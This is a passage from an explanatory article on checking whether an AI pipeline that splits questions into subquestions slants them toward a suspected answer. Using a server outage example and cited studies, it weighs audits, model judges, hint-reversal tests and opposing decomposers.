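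Word counts suit questions that already name everything the answerer needs to look up, but they have limits even there. When Khot and colleagues removed the trained model that helped choose between decompositions and relied on word overlap alone, their system's score fell from 87.9 to 80.5 on one set of questions and from 61.8 to 57.5 on another.

Comparing meanings would handle rephrasing better, and Roy Dipta and Ferraro's 89% coverage figure comes from such a measure. But that measure checks whether the questions cover what a claim contains, and the manager's question contains nothing about servers without the update.

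The count of unused subanswers is more promising as a way to flag a decomposition for review than as a reason to reject it. For example, the answerer might report that servers without the update failed too, while the final explanation omits this. A reviewer should see that omission, but rejecting the decomposition would discard the subquestions that uncovered the inconvenient fact. The check can catch a recomposer that ignores evidence, but it can't detect that a decomposer left out a subquestion that would have produced that evidence.

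### Auditing for validity

Another approach is to have people judge whether each decomposition is a sensible way to answer the question. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, inspected 120 decompositions by the open model Qwen2.5-72B. A valid decomposition had to be consistent with the original question and preserve the intended steps of reasoning. They judged 103 (86%) valid, though with a sample of this size the true rate could be from about 78% to 91%.

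A valid decomposition of the questions in that study leaves little room for bias. One of the questions is which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. Its subquestions are which countries were the founding members, what their capitals are, and which of those capitals is farthest north. Anyone who answers all three correctly must reach the right answer, so the list can't be chosen to favor a different one.

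No short list of answers settles the cause of the outage in the same way. Each answer only makes the update a more or less likely cause, so many lists fit the question, and some lead to opposite conclusions. An auditor would have little reason to reject the biased list, because every question on it is relevant and the investigation looks sensible.

Comparing a list with a trusted reference would be more likely to reveal the omission. Madhwal and colleagues also had a model compare Qwen's decompositions with human-verified reference versions, and Qwen's covered 87% of the reference steps on average. A company that often investigates outages could write a reference list that includes the question about servers without the update. Writing one is harder for an unfamiliar problem, because nobody yet knows what belongs on the list.

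The same study tests a check that needs no reference list. A model answers the original question directly, answers it again through subquestions, and withholds its answer if the two disagree. This check detected wrong answers better than asking the model whether it was sure in 17 of 18 combinations of model and question set, on a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms.

For the outage, the direct call should receive the server logs but not the manager's remark. Its answer could then account for the failure of the other servers, even though no subquestion asked about them. If its answer differs from the pipeline's, a reviewer has a reason to look for a missing question, but the difference doesn't show which answer is wrong. When GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave conflicting answers in the study, both answers were wrong about two thirds of the time. The check also misses any error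 that both routes share, such as a learned assumption that updates usually cause outages. Madhwal and colleagues used only decompositions they had verified by hand, so their results don't show how often this check would expose a biased one.

### Using a model to judge the whole set

A model can also read all the questions together and judge whether they focus too much on one answer. In *Lost in the Maze*, Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this for AI agents that searched the web. Their judge, OpenAI's o3, received the original question, the agent's search queries and the correct answer, but not the pages the agent had found. It flagged a run for confirmation bias if more than half of the agent's searches were about the same wrong answer. In one example, the correct answer was a Kenyan actor, but the agent kept searching for Filipina actresses.

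The judge flagged between 6.7% and 9.7% of 300 runs for each of four search systems. The most accurate system, with 56% of answers correct, also had the highest share of flagged runs, so a low share doesn't indicate accuracy. Yen and colleagues consider current models reliable at simple yes-or-no checks like this one, but they cite agreement with human judges only for different prompts, which check whether sources support an agent's claims.

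The larger difficulty is that this judge needs to know the correct answer, which someone overseeing a hard investigation doesn't have. Without it, the judge could report that most of the subquestions concern the update, but that isn't necessarily a fault, since questions about a suspected cause can be the ones most likely to rule it out. The judge would also overlook an agent that investigated only one answer and happened to be right, although the same habit could mislead the agent next time.

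A judge without the correct answer could instead estimate how informative each subquestion is. This should show that "Did servers with the update fail?" is nearly useless. But the judge could recommend the question about the other servers only if it generated that question itself, and a judge built on the same model as the decomposer may not.

### Reversing the hint

A counterfactual test changes what the decomposer has reason to favour and leaves everything else the same. For the outage, a tester writes two versions of the manager's message. One ends with "I think it was the update" and the other with "I think it was the surge in traffic". The decomposer produces 20 lists for each version, and someone who can't see the manager's remarks sorts the subquestions by topic. The results might look like this, with invented figures:

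| Topic | Lists that include it when the manager suspects the update | Lists that include it when the manager suspects the traffic |
|---|---|---|
| When the outage began | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Faults in the update | 18 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Traffic levels on Tuesday | 7 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Servers without the update | 6 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

If the remark had no effect, a gap as large as the one in the last row would arise by chance about one time in 100. A tester who compared ten topics would have roughly a one in ten chance of finding at least one gap that large by chance, so it is best to choose the important topics before seeing the lists.

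The tester can also estimate how much the difference matters. In the earlier example with likelihood ratios, the first three answers put the probability that the update was at fault at 89%, and the answer about servers without the update reduced it to 33%. Suppose every list obtains the first three answers and the lists differ only in whether they ask about the other servers. The recomposer's average probability is then

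- 0.70 × 89% + 0.30 × 33% = 72% when the manager suspects the update
- 0.25 × 89% + 0.75 × 33% = 47% when the manager suspects the traffic

The manager's remark has moved the average by 25 points, even though the recomposer never saw it and weighed every answer correctly.

The tester doesn't need to know the correct answer to run this test, but does need a hint that they can change. The test measures bias in how the model chooses subquestions, so a difference between the lists isn't always harmful. The tester still has to check whether the extra questions could count against the suspected cause or only for it.

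Changing only the hint also won't reveal a bias that both versions share. A third version, "What caused Tuesday's outage?", would show whether naming the update matters. If the subquestion about the other servers appears much more often with this version, naming the update was probably suppressing it. This comparison still wouldn't reveal a bias from training, because it would affect all three versions.

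Xiao and Yu did something similar to this test when they gave search agents wrong and correct hints. Because the test takes dozens of runs, it is better suited to evaluating a decomposer before deployment than to checking each list in daily use.

### Guessing the favoured answer

A simpler test can use the same 40 lists. A reader sees one list at a time, without the manager's remark or the subanswers, and guesses which cause the manager suspected. If the remark has no effect on the lists, the reader will be right about half the time.

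For two equally common hints, the best accuracy that any reader could achieve is

1/2 + *D*/2

where *D* is the *total variation distance* between the lists produced under each hint. This is the largest difference that any yes-or-no feature of a list can show between the two hints. Suppose a reader looks only at whether the list asks about servers without the update. That feature appears in 75% of the lists in one group and 30% in the other, a difference of 0.45, which gives an accuracy of 72.5%. The reader guesses "update" when the question is missing and "traffic" when it is present, and is right for 29 of the 40 lists. Someone guessing at random would do that well only about three times in 1,000. A reader who also noticed the questions about traffic levels would probably do better.

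Unlike sorting by topic, this test doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what a slanted list looks like. A reader can use the order of the questions, their level of detail or a combination of topics. Leading wording would also give the answer away, so a tester who wants to measure selection alone should first have someone rewrite the subquestions neutrally.

Leaving out the subanswers is important, because the students in Swann, Giuliano and Wegner's interview experiment noticed less bias in the questions when they also heard the replies. The experiment gives some evidence that people can detect a slant from questions alone, although its questions were chosen to be one-sided and some were loaded. Having a person or a model guess a decomposer's favoured answer from the subquestions alone is still a proposal.

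A score near 50% doesn't prove that the lists are neutral, since the reader may have missed the differences. The individual guesses can still reveal a slant. Suppose the decomposer uses an old checklist that asks only about recent changes. It produces the same list for both remarks, and the reader guesses "update" all 40 times. The score is exactly 50%, but the lists are probably slanted towards the update. The tester should therefore allow "can't tell" as a reply and record which way the guesses lean.

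A high score has the same limitation as a difference in the hint test, because a reader may also recognise when a decomposer is trying to disprove the manager's theory. In daily use, when there is only one list and no known hint, a confident guess is a reason to look for missing questions but not to reject the list.

### Adding an independent or opposing decomposer

Reversing the hint and guessing the favoured answer can reveal a slant, but they don't supply the missing question, which a second decomposer might do. An *independent* decomposer works from the original question without seeing the manager's remark or the first list. An *opposing* decomposer is told to investigate the possibility that the first list neglects.

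Suppose the first decomposer has produced the biased list about the outage. An opposing decomposer receives that list and an instruction to find out whether something other than the update was responsible. It might add:

- Did servers without the update also fail?
- Did any server fail before it received the update?
- How did Tuesday's traffic compare with a normal Tuesday's?

The pipeline answers both sets in isolated contexts and passes every subanswer to the recomposer. If one subanswer is that the other servers also failed, the update could become the less likely explanation, as in the likelihood example.

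A well-known result in economics supports this approach. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied people who want to influence a decision and can withhold facts but can't lie about them. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows what a party wants and what facts it could have may not need a second party, because she can assume that any facts it withholds hurt its case. A less sophisticated one can be misled by a single party, or by several that want the same thing. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can lead her to the decision she would have made with all the facts, because whenever she is about to decide wrongly, at least one party would gain from revealing facts that correct her.

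That argument works reasonably well for a yes-or-no question, where one decomposer can argue that the update was the cause and the other that it was not, but less well when there are several possible causes. Suppose one decomposer argues for the update and another for the traffic, but the real cause was an expired security certificate. Arguing for either position gives no reason to include a subquestion about certificates. A pipeline could add a decomposer for each known cause, or instruct one to look for causes that the others have not mentioned.

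The economists' parties already have the facts and choose whether to reveal them, while a decomposer has to generate a question before anyone can learn the answer. Competition gives a decomposer an incentive to mention the other servers, but that doesn't help if it never comes up with them as a possibility.

Two decomposers may well have the same blind spot, especially if they use the same model. Suppose each misses a crucial question with probability *m*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The probability that both miss it is

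*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If *m* is 30%, two independent decomposers both miss the question 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss it 19.5% of the time. With a correlation of 1, the second decomposer doesn't help. Using models from different companies should lower the correlation, but similar training data will probably keep it above zero.

An opposing decomposer can introduce its own bias. It might ask about traffic in six slightly different ways, and a recomposer that counts subanswers would treat one piece of evidence as six. Even a careful reader may be affected, given the finding that a branch of a fault tree seems more important when it is split into several branches. Grouping the subquestions by topic before recomposition would reduce this risk. If the update was at fault, the opposing questions should produce little evidence that it wasn't, but a recomposer that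 tries to give both sides equal weight could still be undecided.

The existing evidence is encouraging but indirect. Brenner and colleagues reduced people's bias just by having them consider the side they hadn't heard. Instructions to look for opposing evidence improved several of the search agents that Xiao and Yu tested, though one became less accurate. A developer could test the idea by running the pipeline on past outages with known causes, using one decomposer, two independent ones, and an opposing pair. Each version would get the same total number of subquestions, because otherwise a second decomposer might help only by adding more.

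Engineers could also use past outages to find subquestions that both decomposers miss. If an expired certificate once brought the service down and neither decomposer ever generates a question about certificates, an engineer can add one to every investigation.
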